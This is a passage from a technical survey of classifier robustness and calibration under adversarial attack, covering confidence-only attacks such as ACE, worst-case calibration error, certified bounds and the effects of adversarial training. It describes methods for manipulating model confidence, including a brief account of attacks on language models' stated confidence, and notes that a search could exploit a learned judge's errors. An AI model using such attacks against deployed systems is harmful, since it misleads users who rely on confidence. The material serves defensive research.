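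Human judgement has other problems as a standard. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* objects that asking people about arbitrary new inputs is slow and expensive, and that their judgements may have adversarial examples too. An unreliable human standard would be a serious weakness in AI alignment, Davis's larger concern, where a learned function might judge whether an AI system's actions look good and a powerful search might then find actions that exploit the function's errors. People can also agree on a wrong diagnosis of a medical image, as Cino and colleagues found with dermatologists.

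Human judgements are also matters of degree. If 60% of people see a dog in an image and 40% see a bird, no single label agrees with all of them. A classifier can match the split by assigning a probability of 60% to dog and 40% to bird, but a definition of robustness that requires this applies to the classifier's confidence as well as its label.

### Label changes only at low confidence

Several definitions allow the label to change if the classifier was unsure. *RoMA* (2021), a method for measuring robustness, counts an error as "distinctly adversarial" only if the classifier's confidence in the wrong label exceeds a threshold, since a user would have reason to doubt a label with 20% confidence but not one with 80%. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) requires the label to stay constant only if the logit margin at the original input is large enough. *Learning Security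 Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) applies a similar condition to attackers who can easily change some features of an input. One of its properties is that these attackers cannot overturn a high-confidence detection without changing at least one feature in each of several groups.

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) distinguishes an asymmetric version of global robustness from a symmetric one. The asymmetric version forbids any change of label within ε of a confident prediction, while the symmetric version forbids a change only if both predictions are confident. In the paper's example, a classifier's logit lead equals its single input x, the confidence threshold is 0.75, and ε = 1.5. Moving x from 1.1 to −0.4 changes the label and lowers confidence from just above 0.75 to 0.60. The classifier therefore violates the asymmetric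 version, but it satisfies the symmetric one because inputs with confident predictions of different classes are at least 2.2 apart.

For two classes, a limit on how fast the probability changes is enough to guarantee low confidence at every change of label. Let f(x) be the predicted probability of class 1, and suppose it changes by at most L per unit of distance. If the classifier predicts class 1 at x and class 0 at some x′ within ε, then f(x′) is at most ½, and therefore

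f(x) ≤ f(x′) + L·‖x − x′‖ ≤ ½ + Lε.

The same argument with the classes exchanged limits the confidence at x′. If an input's label can change within ε, both the original and the changed input therefore have a confidence of at most ½ + Lε. Label invariance within ε still holds for predictions with higher confidence than this.

In the running example, the slope of η is 2η(1 − η), which reaches its maximum of 0.5 at the boundary. With L = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, the bound is 0.625, and the highest confidence at any input whose label can change is 0.622. The Bayes classifier with accurate probabilities therefore passes this test, although 12.1% of its labels are vulnerable under label invariance. The model with a lead of 200x fails. Its probability has a slope of 50 at the boundary, so it can assign a probability near 1 to a label that a tiny change to the input would reverse.

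### Why smoothness is not enough

A classifier that always predicts a probability of ½ has L = 0 and satisfies the bound for every ε. When the classes are equally common, it is also perfectly calibrated, so only refinement distinguishes it from a useful classifier.

Calibration rules out other smooth but useless predictions. A model with a lead of 0.2x changes very slowly, but at x = 2 its confidence is 0.60 and the true probability is 0.98. The low-confidence criterion therefore makes sense only together with calibration and refinement. The function η meets all three requirements whenever its slope is at most L. If η is steeper, a classifier must make its probabilities somewhat less accurate to stay within the bound.

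In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) measured this cost on CIFAR-10 by training networks with different limits on how fast the logits can change. With a Lipschitz constant of 1, accuracy was 63.1% and average confidence was 23 percentage points lower. With a constant of 128, accuracy rose to 88.6%, but the network was overconfident by 5.5 points. Their method adjusts the constant during training until temperature scaling would no longer change the predictions. The constant settled at about 35, with an accuracy of 86.6% and an ECE of 0.79%.

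Such a Lipschitz constant is too large to give a useful bound on confidence. Kalita and Singh's inequality implies that a change of size ε to the input can alter the label only if the logit margin is at most √2·Lε, where L is the Lipschitz constant. A margin of m corresponds to a confidence of at most 1/(1 + exp(−m)). At a radius of 36/255, the bound on confidence is 0.55 for a constant of 1 and 0.999 for a constant of 35. The network that Chiron and colleagues calibrated might still have low confidence in most places where its label changes, but its Lipschitz constant doesn't guarantee this.

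The true probabilities may also change sharply over a short distance. Another commenter on Davis's essay doubts that many real categories have smooth boundaries, and gives the example of whether a business plan will succeed, which a tiny change can greatly affect. The choice of distance measure matters too. If L is large enough for the classifier to respond to a new object in a photograph, the classifier can also respond to noise that is the same size by that measure but that nobody notices.

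### Ideal Bayesian networks

A classifier can also avoid confident changes of label by becoming unsure wherever it lacks data. Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, prove that an ideal Bayesian neural network would do this. They count a small change to an input as adversarial only if the network is highly confident both before and after it and predicts different classes. They also count confident predictions on inputs far from any training data as adversarial.

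A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of many possible networks, weighted by how plausible each is given the training data. The networks agree near the training examples and can disagree elsewhere. If one gives class 1 a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.01, their average is 0.5. Gal and Smith measure the disagreement by mutual information, the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Entropy measures uncertainty and is 1 bit for even odds. The mutual information for these two networks is about 0.92 bits. If both predicted 0.5, marking the input as ambiguous, it would be 0 because their predictions would be the same.

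Their proof needs these assumptions:

1. No training input has two different labels, and every network in the average fits the training labels with complete certainty.
2. The network's output stays the same under every transformation that leaves the true class probabilities unchanged, such as shifting a digit slightly.
3. The average prediction changes continuously with the input, so each training example, and each transformed copy of it, has a ball around it in which the prediction stays confident.
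4. Outside all these balls, mutual information is high enough to rule out a confident prediction.

Suppose "confident" means a probability above 0.9. Inside a ball, the network confidently predicts the training example's label, which the proof treats as correct. Outside the balls, mutual information exceeds 0.47 bits, the entropy of a 90:10 prediction. The entropy of the average prediction is at least as large as the mutual information, so the confidence must be below 0.9. The network therefore makes no confident errors inside or outside the balls.

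The theorem does not show that such a network exists, as Gal and Smith acknowledge. Continuity forces a gap between confident regions of different classes, but the theorem allows that gap to be however small. The Lipschitz bound sets a minimum. With two classes, inputs given different labels at 0.9 confidence must be at least 0.8/L apart. Gal and Smith suspect a link between the Lipschitz constant and a Bayesian network's uncertainty, but do not establish one.

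The first assumption is the hardest to accept near a decision boundary. In the running example, some training inputs at 0.1 belong to class 0 and others to class 1, so a network that is certain about each of them is badly calibrated. Gal and Smith write that the proof could allow for ambiguity by using mutual information instead of total entropy. A network could then be uncertain near training data where the labels are ambiguous, as well as elsewhere, where it has too little training data.

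To approximate the ideal, they generated images of the digits 0, 1 and 4 and trained a Bayesian network with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an accurate but very slow way of sampling plausible networks. They then attacked it and an ordinary network. At the larger of two perturbation limits, the attack changed 97% of the ordinary network's labels and 32% of the Bayesian network's. Random noise of the same size changed 3% of the ordinary network's labels and 23% of the Bayesian network's, so the Bayesian network handled noise much worse by the standard of label invariance. But its predictions on attacked images had an average entropy of 0.59, compared with 0.03 for the ordinary network, which was almost certain of its wrong answers.

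Larger networks need approximations that take less computation. A common one keeps dropout on after training and averages the predictions. Gal and Smith found that dropout leaves "holes" far from the training data, where the network is confident about images that show no digit at all. They built an attack on these holes that needs only the network's uncertainty estimates. It searches a grid of generated images for confident predictions, then picks the images furthest from the training data. Averaging several separately trained dropout networks closed some of the holes, but not all.

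## Confidence when an adversary chooses the inputs

A change of label at low confidence does little harm as long as users can rely on the confidence. The main objection to calibration as a target for robustness is that an attacker may be able to make the confidence unreliable. Calibration is an average over the inputs that normally occur, but an attacker can submit inputs that hardly ever occur. A classifier can therefore be well calibrated on ordinary data and confidently wrong on nearly every input that an attacker has changed.

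An extreme version of the running example illustrates the objection. Suppose a model reports η(x) everywhere except in narrow pockets, where it gives the less likely class a probability of 99%. The pockets are 0.001 wide and lie at ±0.25, ±0.75, ±1.25 and so on. Only about 0.2% of ordinary inputs fall into one, so the model's ECE is at most 0.2%. But every input is within 0.25 of a pocket on its own side of the boundary, so an attacker with ε = 0.25 can move every input into a pocket. On the attacked inputs, the model's accuracy is 15.9% and its confidence is 99%, which gives an ECE of 83%.

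Real networks have a similar weakness, since they often misclassify adversarial examples with high confidence. An attacker can also cause confident errors without altering any inputs. In the running example, someone who submits only class 0 inputs above x = 1 makes a perfectly calibrated classifier wrong every time, with at least 88% confidence. Kalita and Singh list both adversarial inputs and a changed mix of classes as sources of misleading confidence. Developers can estimate the new mix from unlabelled data and correct for it, but only if the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. An attacker who picks unusual members of a class breaks that condition.

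The objection is right about ordinary calibration, but researchers can set a stricter requirement by measuring calibration after an attacker has changed every input by up to ε. Robust error likewise starts from ordinary inputs and takes the worst perturbation of each one.

### Attacks that leave the label alone

Most attacks try to change the label. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, attacked only the confidence. Their method, called ACE, works on one image at a time:

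1. Compute how the network's confidence changes with each pixel value.
2. If the label is correct, change every pixel value by ε in the direction that lowers the confidence. If the label is wrong, change it in the direction that raises the confidence.
3. Check that the label is still the same. If it isn't, reduce ε and try again.

In one example, an ImageNet network correctly labelled a photograph of a tank with high confidence and mislabelled a pair of binoculars as a tank with low confidence. After the attack, it was more confident about the binoculars. Under the strongest attack tried on this network, about 20% of its most confident predictions were wrong.

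Attacks on a classifier's confidence can use smaller perturbations than ordinary attacks, which achieve nothing unless they push an input to the decision boundary. A confidence attack does some damage as soon as one wrong prediction has higher confidence than a correct one.

Such attacks are also harder to notice. Galil and El-Yaniv imagine a lender that approves only the applicants its model is most confident will repay. An attacker who wants the lender to fail could raise the model's confidence in applicants who will default. The lender would not detect this by monitoring the model's accuracy, because the accuracy would not change.

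The attack also worked against more elaborate confidence estimates, such as the average prediction of several networks. It doesn't require access to the target network's weights, because an attacker can compute the gradients on other networks and query the target only for its predicted labels. But the attacker needs the true label of each image to know whether to raise or lower the confidence.

Other attacks need no labels. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) describes one that makes a model less certain about every input. If a hospital orders more tests whenever its model is unsure, such an attack could overload the hospital. The opposite attack makes the model more certain about every input, so doubtful cases no longer reach a person.

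Researchers have extended confidence attacks beyond images. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) studies classifiers for graphs, which are sets of linked items. Even the smallest changes found by gradient methods often alter a graph classifier's label, so attacking its confidence alone requires a more careful search. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tests the confidence that language models state in words. The attacks raised GPT-4's ECE in most cases. Llama-3 70B was probably more overconfident already, so a successful attack that lowered its stated confidence could reduce its ECE and make it look better calibrated.

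### Four ways to attack calibration

Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration Under Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much damage such attacks do to calibration. They generalised ACE into four attacks, each of which raises or lowers the probability of either the true label or the predicted one. All four stop before the predicted label changes, so the network's accuracy stays the same. The table gives the ECE, computed with equal numbers of predictions in each bin, for ε = 2/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10:

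| Attack | ImageNet, standard training | ImageNet, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, standard training | CIFAR-10, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.70% | 9.03% | 3.06% | 20.69% |
| Lower the true label's probability | 47.23% | 11.62% | 18.79% | 23.51% |
| Raise the true label's probability | 1.06% | 7.36% | 2.49% | 21.84% |
| Lower the predicted label's probability | 25.17% | 13.54% | 11.87% | 25.59% |
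| Raise the predicted label's probability | 23.72% | 0.91% | 5.19% | 11.92% |

The ImageNet networks are ResNet-50s. The standard one labels about 76% of images correctly, so an attack that raises its confidence to nearly 100% on every image should produce a calibration error of about 24%, close to the 23.72% in the table. Lowering the true label's probability produces twice as much calibration error, because it makes the network less confident when it is right and more confident when it is wrong. The underconfident and overconfident predictions largely fall into different bins, so their errors don't cancel.

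Adversarial training limited the increase on ImageNet to 4.5 percentage points, compared with 43.5 for the standard network. But the adversarially trained networks were worse calibrated before any attack. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network's ECE without an attack was higher than the standard network's under the worst of the four attacks. Raising the confidence of either adversarially trained network reduced its ECE, so both were underconfident.

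Emde and colleagues point out that an attacker could also exploit calibration monitoring. If operators withdraw a model whenever its calibration looks abnormal, an attacker can force a shutdown without causing any wrong labels.

### Worst-case calibration error

The worst-case calibration error is the largest ECE that an attacker can cause by perturbing each of N test inputs within ε:

max over ‖δ₁‖ ≤ ε, …, ‖δ_N‖ ≤ ε of ECE(x₁ + δ₁, …, x_N + δ_N).

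Each perturbed input keeps its original label, as in the definition of robust error. The maximum is over all perturbations jointly, because an input's effect on the ECE depends on which other inputs share its bin.

Unlike robust error, worst-case calibration error depends on the classifier's confidence. In the running example, suppose an attacker moves every class 1 input down by ε = 0.25 and every class 0 input up by the same amount. The model that outputs η exactly then has an average confidence of 81.6% and an accuracy of 77.3%. All its predictions are overconfident, so its ECE rises from 0 to the difference, 4.3%. The same attack raises the ECE of the overconfident model with a logit lead of 200x from 15.7% to 22.5%. Both models have a robust error of 22.7%.

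These figures are lower limits, since another attack might do more damage. They also show that even the true class probabilities are miscalibrated under attack. No classifier can tell an input that started at 0.1 from one that an attacker moved there.

### A guarantee for the Brier score

An attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case error, so a guarantee requires an upper bound. Emde and colleagues derive one for the Brier score of the event "the predicted label is correct".

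They assume that each input has a certificate for its label and another for its confidence. They obtain both from randomised smoothing, in this case by averaging a network's probabilities over noisy copies of the input. If the averaged confidence is z and the noise has standard deviation σ, a perturbation of Euclidean size R can move the confidence only within the range from

Φ(Φ⁻¹(z) − R/σ) to Φ(Φ⁻¹(z) + R/σ),

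apart from sampling error. Call the ends of this range l and u.

Because the label cannot change, a correct prediction stays correct and a wrong one stays wrong. The squared error of a correct prediction is (1 − z)², which is largest when the confidence falls to l. For a wrong prediction it is z², which is largest when the confidence rises to u. The perturbation of one input doesn't affect the others, so the worst cases add up:

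worst-case Brier score = (1/N) · [sum of (1 − l)² over correct predictions + sum of u² over wrong ones].

Take three inputs in a two-class task, with R = 0.25 and σ = 0.5:

| Prediction | Confidence | Certified range | Squared error | Worst squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.90 | 0.78 to 0.96 | 0.010 | 0.048 |
| Correct | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.85 | 0.090 | 0.240 |
| Wrong | 0.75 | 0.57 to 0.88 | 0.563 | 0.774 |

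The Brier score is 0.221 without an attack, and no attack within this radius can raise it above 0.354. All three ranges lie above one half, so the labels are certified too.

For ImageNet and CIFAR-10 networks smoothed with little noise, the worst-case Brier score at a radius of 0.25 was about twice the ordinary score. With more noise, the worst-case score was less than half again as high as the ordinary score, but those networks had worse scores at small radii.

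### Why ECE is harder to bound

The confidences that maximise the Brier score don't always maximise the ECE. Suppose a test set has two predictions and ECE uses ten equal bins. One prediction is correct, with a certified confidence range of 0.62 to 0.85, and the other is wrong, with a range of 0.55 to 0.68. The Brier score is highest at confidences of 0.62 and 0.68. Both fall into the bin from 0.6 to 0.7, where underconfidence of 0.38 partly cancels overconfidence of 0.68, so the ECE is 0.15. If the attacker instead lowers the wrong prediction's confidence to just under 0.60, the predictions fall into different bins and the ECE is about 0.49.

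An attacker therefore has to choose a bin for each input as well as a confidence. Emde and colleagues write this as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables are whole numbers and others can vary continuously. Let a_{n,m} be 1 if input n goes into bin m and 0 otherwise, let z_{n,m} be its confidence there, and let c_n be 1 if its label is correct and 0 otherwise. The program maximises

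(1/N) · Σ_m | Σ_n a_{n,m} (c_n − z_{n,m}) |,

subject to two conditions. Each input goes into exactly one bin, and its confidence must lie both in that bin and in its certified range.

With 2,000 inputs and 15 bins, the program has 30,000 yes-or-no variables, too many to try every combination. Emde and colleagues use a solver that first lets each a_{n,m} take values between 0 and 1. It then alternates between improving the assignments and the confidences, while increasing the penalty for breaking the conditions. The solver takes less than two minutes for 7,000 inputs, and it found errors up to about 20 percentage points larger than those found by a simpler gradient-based method.

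The result is still approximate. The solver may stop before it finds the worst combination, in which case the reported value is too low to be a guarantee. The certified ranges may also include confidences that no real perturbation can produce, which would make the value too high. The calculation covers only inputs with certified labels and measures the ECE of only one test set.

The ECE can never exceed the average distance between confidence and correctness, so averaging the largest possible distance for each input gives a strict upper limit. For the two predictions above, this limit is 0.53. But it ignores cancellation within bins. For a perfectly calibrated classifier whose confidence is always 0.8, the limit is 0.32 even when ε is zero.

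### Adversarial calibration training

Emde and colleagues also tried to lower the worst-case calibration error through training. Their method, adversarial calibration training, searches each batch for the perturbations that most damage calibration, then trains the network on the perturbed inputs with ordinary cross-entropy. One version searches for the worst Brier score, and the other uses the mixed-integer program to search for the worst ECE.

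They applied it for ten extra passes through the data to CIFAR-10 networks that had already gone through adversarial training. As a control, they gave other networks the same amount of extra ordinary adversarial training. The table gives the approximate worst-case ECE of the best-calibrated network from each method, among those within 3 percentage points of the highest certified accuracy:

| Training | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.20 | Radius 0.50 | Radius 1.00 |
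|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 10.90% | 27.83% | 49.30% | 56.36% |
| Same, with extra training | 9.99% | 27.15% | 42.72% | 51.71% |
| Calibration training, Brier version | 9.97% | 27.07% | 41.32% | 52.13% |
| Calibration training, ECE version | 10.06% | 27.22% | 42.16% | 47.08% |

At a radius of 1, the ECE version reduced the error by 9.3 percentage points, but the control, extra adversarial training alone, achieved half of that. At smaller radii, the new method hardly improved on the control. It also reduced the error on CIFAR-100 and on sets of clothing images and house numbers, but Emde and colleagues report no such control for those datasets. On ImageNet, it reduced the error by only about 1 or 2 points.

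The remaining errors are too large for the confidence to be much use under attack, and the results are worse for changes about the size of the original attacks. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by 2/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of 3.04. At a radius of 3, two smoothed ImageNet networks had an approximate worst-case ECE of 81% and 83%, and a certified accuracy of only about 20%.

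Emde and colleagues also found a trade-off between calibration and label invariance. Networks with high certified accuracy tended to have low worst-case calibration error at small radii but high error at large radii. This is likely because a big gap between the two highest probabilities makes a label easier to certify but can also make the network overconfident. If so, the trade-off doesn't depend on ambiguous inputs.

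### A cheaper estimate for medical images

Randomised smoothing is expensive, and Emde and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each input. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, propose a method that needs no noisy copies or retraining. It bounds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin under perturbations of Euclidean size R:

gap under attack ≤ measured gap + √(ln(2/α) / (2m)) + L·R.

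The first term on the right is the gap on ordinary data. The second allows for chance variation in a bin of m inputs, with α = 0.05 as the permitted probability of error. The third is an upper limit on how much an attack can change the confidence, where L is the most that confidence can change per unit of distance. For a bin with 200 inputs, a measured gap of 0.04, L = 1 and R = 0.1, the bound is 0.04 + 0.096 + 0.1, or about 0.24.

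The bound applies only to inputs that an adversary cannot move to another confidence bin, so the method ignores inputs whose confidence is within L·R of a bin's edge. With L = 1, R = 0.1 and bins of width 0.1, no inputs would remain. The method therefore needs wide bins or a confidence that changes slowly with the input.

The main weakness is that L is only estimated. Fillioux and colleagues compute the gradient of the confidence at each input and use the largest gradient length in the bin. The slope may be much steeper a short distance from those inputs, so the estimate can be too small and the bound isn't a certificate in the strict sense. The second term also doesn't cover labels that an attacker changes. With a valid L, a label could not change in a bin above 0.5, because its probability would stay above one half, but it might change in a lower bin or when L is estimated.

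The tests covered 11 sets of medical images, such as blood cells and retinal scans, with four networks and five kinds of perturbation at R = 0.1. On the eight datasets whose test images resembled the data used to compute the bounds, the measured gap stayed below the bound in 90% to 99% of bins for the two smaller transformers. Bounds based on ordinary calibration error on perturbed images held in fewer than half of the bins. A rate of 90% is below the 95% that α = 0.05 would suggest, although chance in small test bins could explain some of the failures.

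The bounds are also loose. For these networks, they differed from the measured gaps by 0.32 to 0.50 on average, so a bin with a true gap of 0.05 might have a bound of about 0.45. The bounds failed more often on three sets of organ scans whose test data differed from the rest, where they held in 23% to 57% of bins for one network, ResNet-18. Fillioux and colleagues call the work an exploratory first step.

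### Does adversarial training protect confidence?

Ledda and colleagues argue that adversarial training already protects uncertainty estimates, so developers may not need a separate defence. They begin with an input whose true probability of class 1 is z. Suppose an attacker can lower the probability that the network gives to the correct class by β, whichever class that is. If the network predicts α for class 1, its average training loss is

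−z log(α − β) − (1 − z) log(1 − α − β),

which is lowest at α = z − β(2z − 1). For z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the network should predict 0.74. Adversarial training therefore pulls predictions towards one half, as it did in the running example.

This underconfidence could help against attacks that raise confidence, because those attacks start from a lower confidence. Attacks that lower confidence do the most damage at the decision boundary, where a two-class network is least certain, and adversarial training makes the boundary harder to reach. The argument covers only two classes and treats β as fixed, although β depends on the network. It also doesn't prove that an attack changes the confidence less.

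Ledda and colleagues tested 23 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, with ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. They used a signed version of ECE that is positive for underconfidence and negative for overconfidence. The table gives the range across networks:

| Networks | No attack | Attack that lowers confidence | Attack that raises confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 on CIFAR-10 | −0.01 to 0.39 | −0.01 to 0.44 | −0.06 to 0.29 |
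| 8 on ImageNet | −0.01 to 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.31 | −0.28 to 0.07 |

Before the attacks, all but two of the networks were underconfident. Attacks that raised confidence made only five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks overconfident.

This protection is weaker than it seems. The attack greatly raised one ImageNet network's confidence, but because the network had been underconfident, this reduced its signed error from 0.17 to 0.01. If developers had already corrected the underconfidence with temperature scaling, the same attack would probably have made the network overconfident.

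The researchers therefore also measured the uncertainty span, the difference between the highest and lowest entropy that an attacker can produce for an input. On CIFAR-10, where the maximum entropy is 2.30 nats, the average span ranged from 0.15 to 0.92. They consider the smallest span unreliable because that network's design hides useful gradients from attacks. The network with the next smallest span, 0.34, had a robust accuracy of only 52.5%, while the one with the largest span had 63.9%. Protecting a network's labels from attack is therefore related to protecting its confidence, but success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other.

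Adversarial training also left some networks open to attacks with unfamiliar images. Ledda and colleagues showed six CIFAR-10 networks photographs from classes absent from their training data, then used entropy to separate these from familiar images. For the network with the largest span, the AUROC was 0.84 without an attack and 0.35 after an attack raised its confidence in the unfamiliar photographs. Under attack, this network was usually more certain about the unfamiliar images than the familiar ones. The attack lowered the AUROC of the other five networks to between 0.64 and 0.68.

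### When bad calibration looks like robustness

Poor calibration can also distort tests of label invariance. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) studies attacks that change words or letters in a text until the classifier's label changes. These attacks usually try a change, check how it affects the classifier's probabilities and continue in the most promising direction. If the classifier gives almost every text a confidence of 99.98%, the probabilities hardly move, so the search gets little guidance.

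Raina and colleagues trained a classifier to tell positive from negative film reviews. They then made it overconfident by dividing its logits by a very small temperature. This changes no labels, so any altered text that fooled the original classifier would fool the overconfident one too. Yet its accuracy under three standard attacks rose sharply:

| Classifier | No attack | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
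|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 89.0% | 17.8% | 20.4% | 20.1% |
| Same classifier, made overconfident | 89.0% | 54.4% | 59.3% | 65.6% |
| Overconfident, attacked with a corrected temperature | 89.0% | 17.8% | 20.5% | 21.6% |
| DDi adversarial training | 87.9% | 56.5% | 61.1% | 66.7% |
| DDi, attacked with a corrected temperature | 87.9% | 18.4% | 23.1% | 22.9% |

An attacker who can see the logits can correct the temperature by copying the classifier and calibrating the copy on labelled examples. The attacker then searches for adversarial texts on the copy and submits them to the original. This attack removed almost all of the classifier's apparent robustness.

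The last two rows are for DDi, a published adversarial training method that was not designed to produce overconfidence. Raina and colleagues traced the overconfidence to a step that rescales the gradients during training. Adding this step to other training methods also made classifiers overconfident and seemingly robust. A developer could therefore report a threefold gain in accuracy under attack without making the classifier much harder to fool.

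Extreme underconfidence had a similar but smaller effect. It raised accuracy under DeepWordBug from 20.1% to 32.2%, and ordinary temperature scaling didn't remove the gain. A direct search for the temperature that maximizes attack success reduced accuracy to 22.0%, but the search requires running the attack many more times. Raina and colleagues recommend that every robustness test include at least ordinary temperature scaling.

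They also found that a high temperature during training can produce real robustness. A classifier trained at a temperature of 200 was 35.2% accurate under DeepWordBug after correction, compared with 21.1% for a similar one trained at a temperature of 1. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by one percentage point.

Temperature is one of several things that can keep an attack from finding a classifier's errors. Kalita and Singh note that methods for detecting attacked inputs often work against a fixed attack but fail once the attacker knows about them. A convincing test therefore needs an attack designed for the defence being tested. This also applies to tests of worst-case calibration, because most attacks on confidence also follow gradients and could stall on an extremely overconfident network. Lipschitz certificates for labels avoid the problem, because rescaling the logits does not change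 the certified radius.

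## Training classifiers to be unsure in the right places

A network learns its confidence from its training targets, the probabilities it is trained to give each class for each input. The usual target gives the recorded label a probability of 1, even if the input is ambiguous. Emde and colleagues' adversarial calibration training keeps this target and changes the inputs. Human soft labels change the target itself. They improved an object detector's calibration in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) and made late training steadier on disputed digits in Pavlovic and colleagues' experiments, but they require several annotators per image. Most other methods must use a single label per image to determine where a network should be unsure.

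### What adversarial training does to confidence

Ordinary adversarial training keeps the target of 1 everywhere within ε of a training example, even beyond the optimal boundary. In the running example, a class 1 input that an attack moves from 0.2 to −0.05 keeps its target of 1, even though class 0 is more likely at that point.

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, treat such targets as wrong labels. They prove, under assumptions about how smoothly the true probabilities vary, that the share of wrong labels grows with ε and with the ambiguity of the data. If every perturbation lowers the true probability of the recorded label from 1 to 0.9, about 10% of the labels in the perturbed training set are wrong. To test the idea, they perturbed a set of CIFAR-10 images once, kept the original labels and trained a network on them with standard training. The network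 overfitted with adversarial perturbations of 16/255, as networks do on noisy labels, but not with Gaussian noise, even at 80/255.

Adversarial training usually makes a network underconfident, even with targets of complete certainty, because perturbed examples of both classes end up at the same points with contradictory labels. In the running example with ε = 0.5, confidence drops from 0.88 to 0.73 at x = 1, the centre of class 1, but only from 0.55 to about 0.52 at x = 0.1. Adversarial training therefore lowers this network's confidence in the wrong places, more on typical inputs than on ambiguous ones. Ledda and colleagues' formula shows the same pattern, giving no change for an evenly ambiguous input and the largest change for a certain one.

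The broadest comparison of real networks is *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022), which compared 71 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench with ordinarily trained networks of the same designs. The robust networks were generally less confident, whether they were right or wrong. Under attack by projected gradient descent, the ordinary networks were more confident in their wrong predictions than in their correct ones, so their confidence was useless for finding errors. The robust networks' confidence still helped. On unaltered images, and under an attack that searches at random instead of following gradients, confidence was about equally useful for finding errors in both groups. Grabinski and colleagues suspect that the robust networks have overfitted to gradient-based attacks.

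Other measurements show that adversarial training worsens calibration on unaltered data. In Emde and colleagues' tests, it raised the ECE on CIFAR-10 from 3% to 21%. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) used a much smaller ε and found that the ECE rose from 2.9% to about 4%, but on corrupted images it fell from 16.6% to about 10%. By contrast, *Soften to Defend* (2024) found better calibration on unaltered images than with ordinary training, though the ECE on attacked images rose steeply as training went on.

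Underconfidence can explain most of this disagreement. Suppose an ordinary network is right on 94% of images, with an average confidence of 0.98, and wrong on the rest, with an average confidence of 0.80. Its overall confidence is 0.97, so it is overconfident by 0.03. Suppose an adversarially trained network is right on 85% of images, with an average confidence of 0.75, and wrong on the rest, with an average confidence of 0.50. It is less confident in its errors than the ordinary network, but its overall confidence is 0.71, so it is underconfident by 0.14. Accuracy falls on corrupted images, where the same low confidence may be about right.

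Grabinski and colleagues define overconfidence as the average confidence in wrong predictions and say it should ideally be zero. This does not test calibration, because in the running example a classifier that reports η exactly still has an average confidence of 0.71 in its errors. They also report an average ECE of 0.67 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks and 0.19 for the robust ones. The 0.67 cannot be an ECE in the usual sense, because a network that is 95% accurate and overconfident throughout has an ECE of at most 0.05. They conclude that robust networks are consistently less overconfident but not always better calibrated.

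One exception to the underconfidence is DDi, the adversarial training method that Raina and colleagues examined, which produced an average confidence of 99.97% on unaltered texts. Temperature scaling can remove underconfidence when it is uniform. In the running example, a temperature of 1 − ε restores the true probabilities exactly, but such an exact correction is rarely possible in real networks.

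### Label smoothing and mixup

Label smoothing moves a fraction s of the target away from the recorded label and spreads it evenly over all K classes. With s = 0.1 and ten classes, the recorded label gets 0.91 and every other class gets 0.01.

Label smoothing would harm a perfect learner. The network that minimises cross-entropy predicts the average target, which for two classes is (1 − s)η(x) + s/2. In the running example with s = 0.1, the prediction falls from 0.98 to 0.93 at x = 2, but only from 0.55 to 0.545 at x = 0.1. Like adversarial training, label smoothing mostly lowers confidence on clear inputs. It helps in practice because real networks tend to overfit their labels and become overconfident.

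Mixup, too, can set a wrong target because it doesn't account for where the boundary lies. It blends inputs and labels in the same proportion, so an equal blend of a class 0 input at −1 and a class 1 input at 3 gives an input at 1 with a target of 0.5, although the true probability of class 1 there is 0.88.

Both still reduce ECE considerably. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, compared them with other methods on the same network design:

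| Training method | ECE, CIFAR-10 | ECE, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.49% | 6.11% |
| Ordinary training, then temperature scaling | 0.80% | 4.26% |
| Label smoothing | 1.07% | 2.76% |
| Mixup | 0.78% | 1.69% |
| Average of several ordinary networks | 0.90% | 2.21% |
| Softer labels for easily attacked images | 0.64% | 2.27% |
| Confidence-calibrated adversarial training | 2.37% | 7.95% |

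The last two methods do adjust the target from point to point, in quite different ways. The figures are averages over whole test sets, so they mostly reflect results on clear images.

### Softer labels for easily attacked inputs

Qin and colleagues first measured how calibration changes with distance from the boundary. They attacked every test image, ranked the images by the smallest Euclidean change that altered the predicted label, and split them into ten equal groups. Accuracy and confidence both rose with distance, and average confidence was above accuracy in every group. Overconfidence was generally worst in the groups easiest to attack and almost absent in the hardest, though on ImageNet the most easily attacked group was relatively well calibrated.

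This is direct evidence that ordinary networks are overconfident on unaltered images near their decision boundaries. It also shows that ranking images by distance from the boundary is informative in these networks, even though nearly every image is within the usual ε of it. Networks trained from different random starts also disagreed most about the easily attacked images.

The training method uses the same groups:

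1. Attack a network to estimate each image's distance from the boundary, and sort the training and validation images into ten groups.
2. Give every recorded label a target of 1.
3. After each pass through the training data, compare average confidence with accuracy in each validation group.
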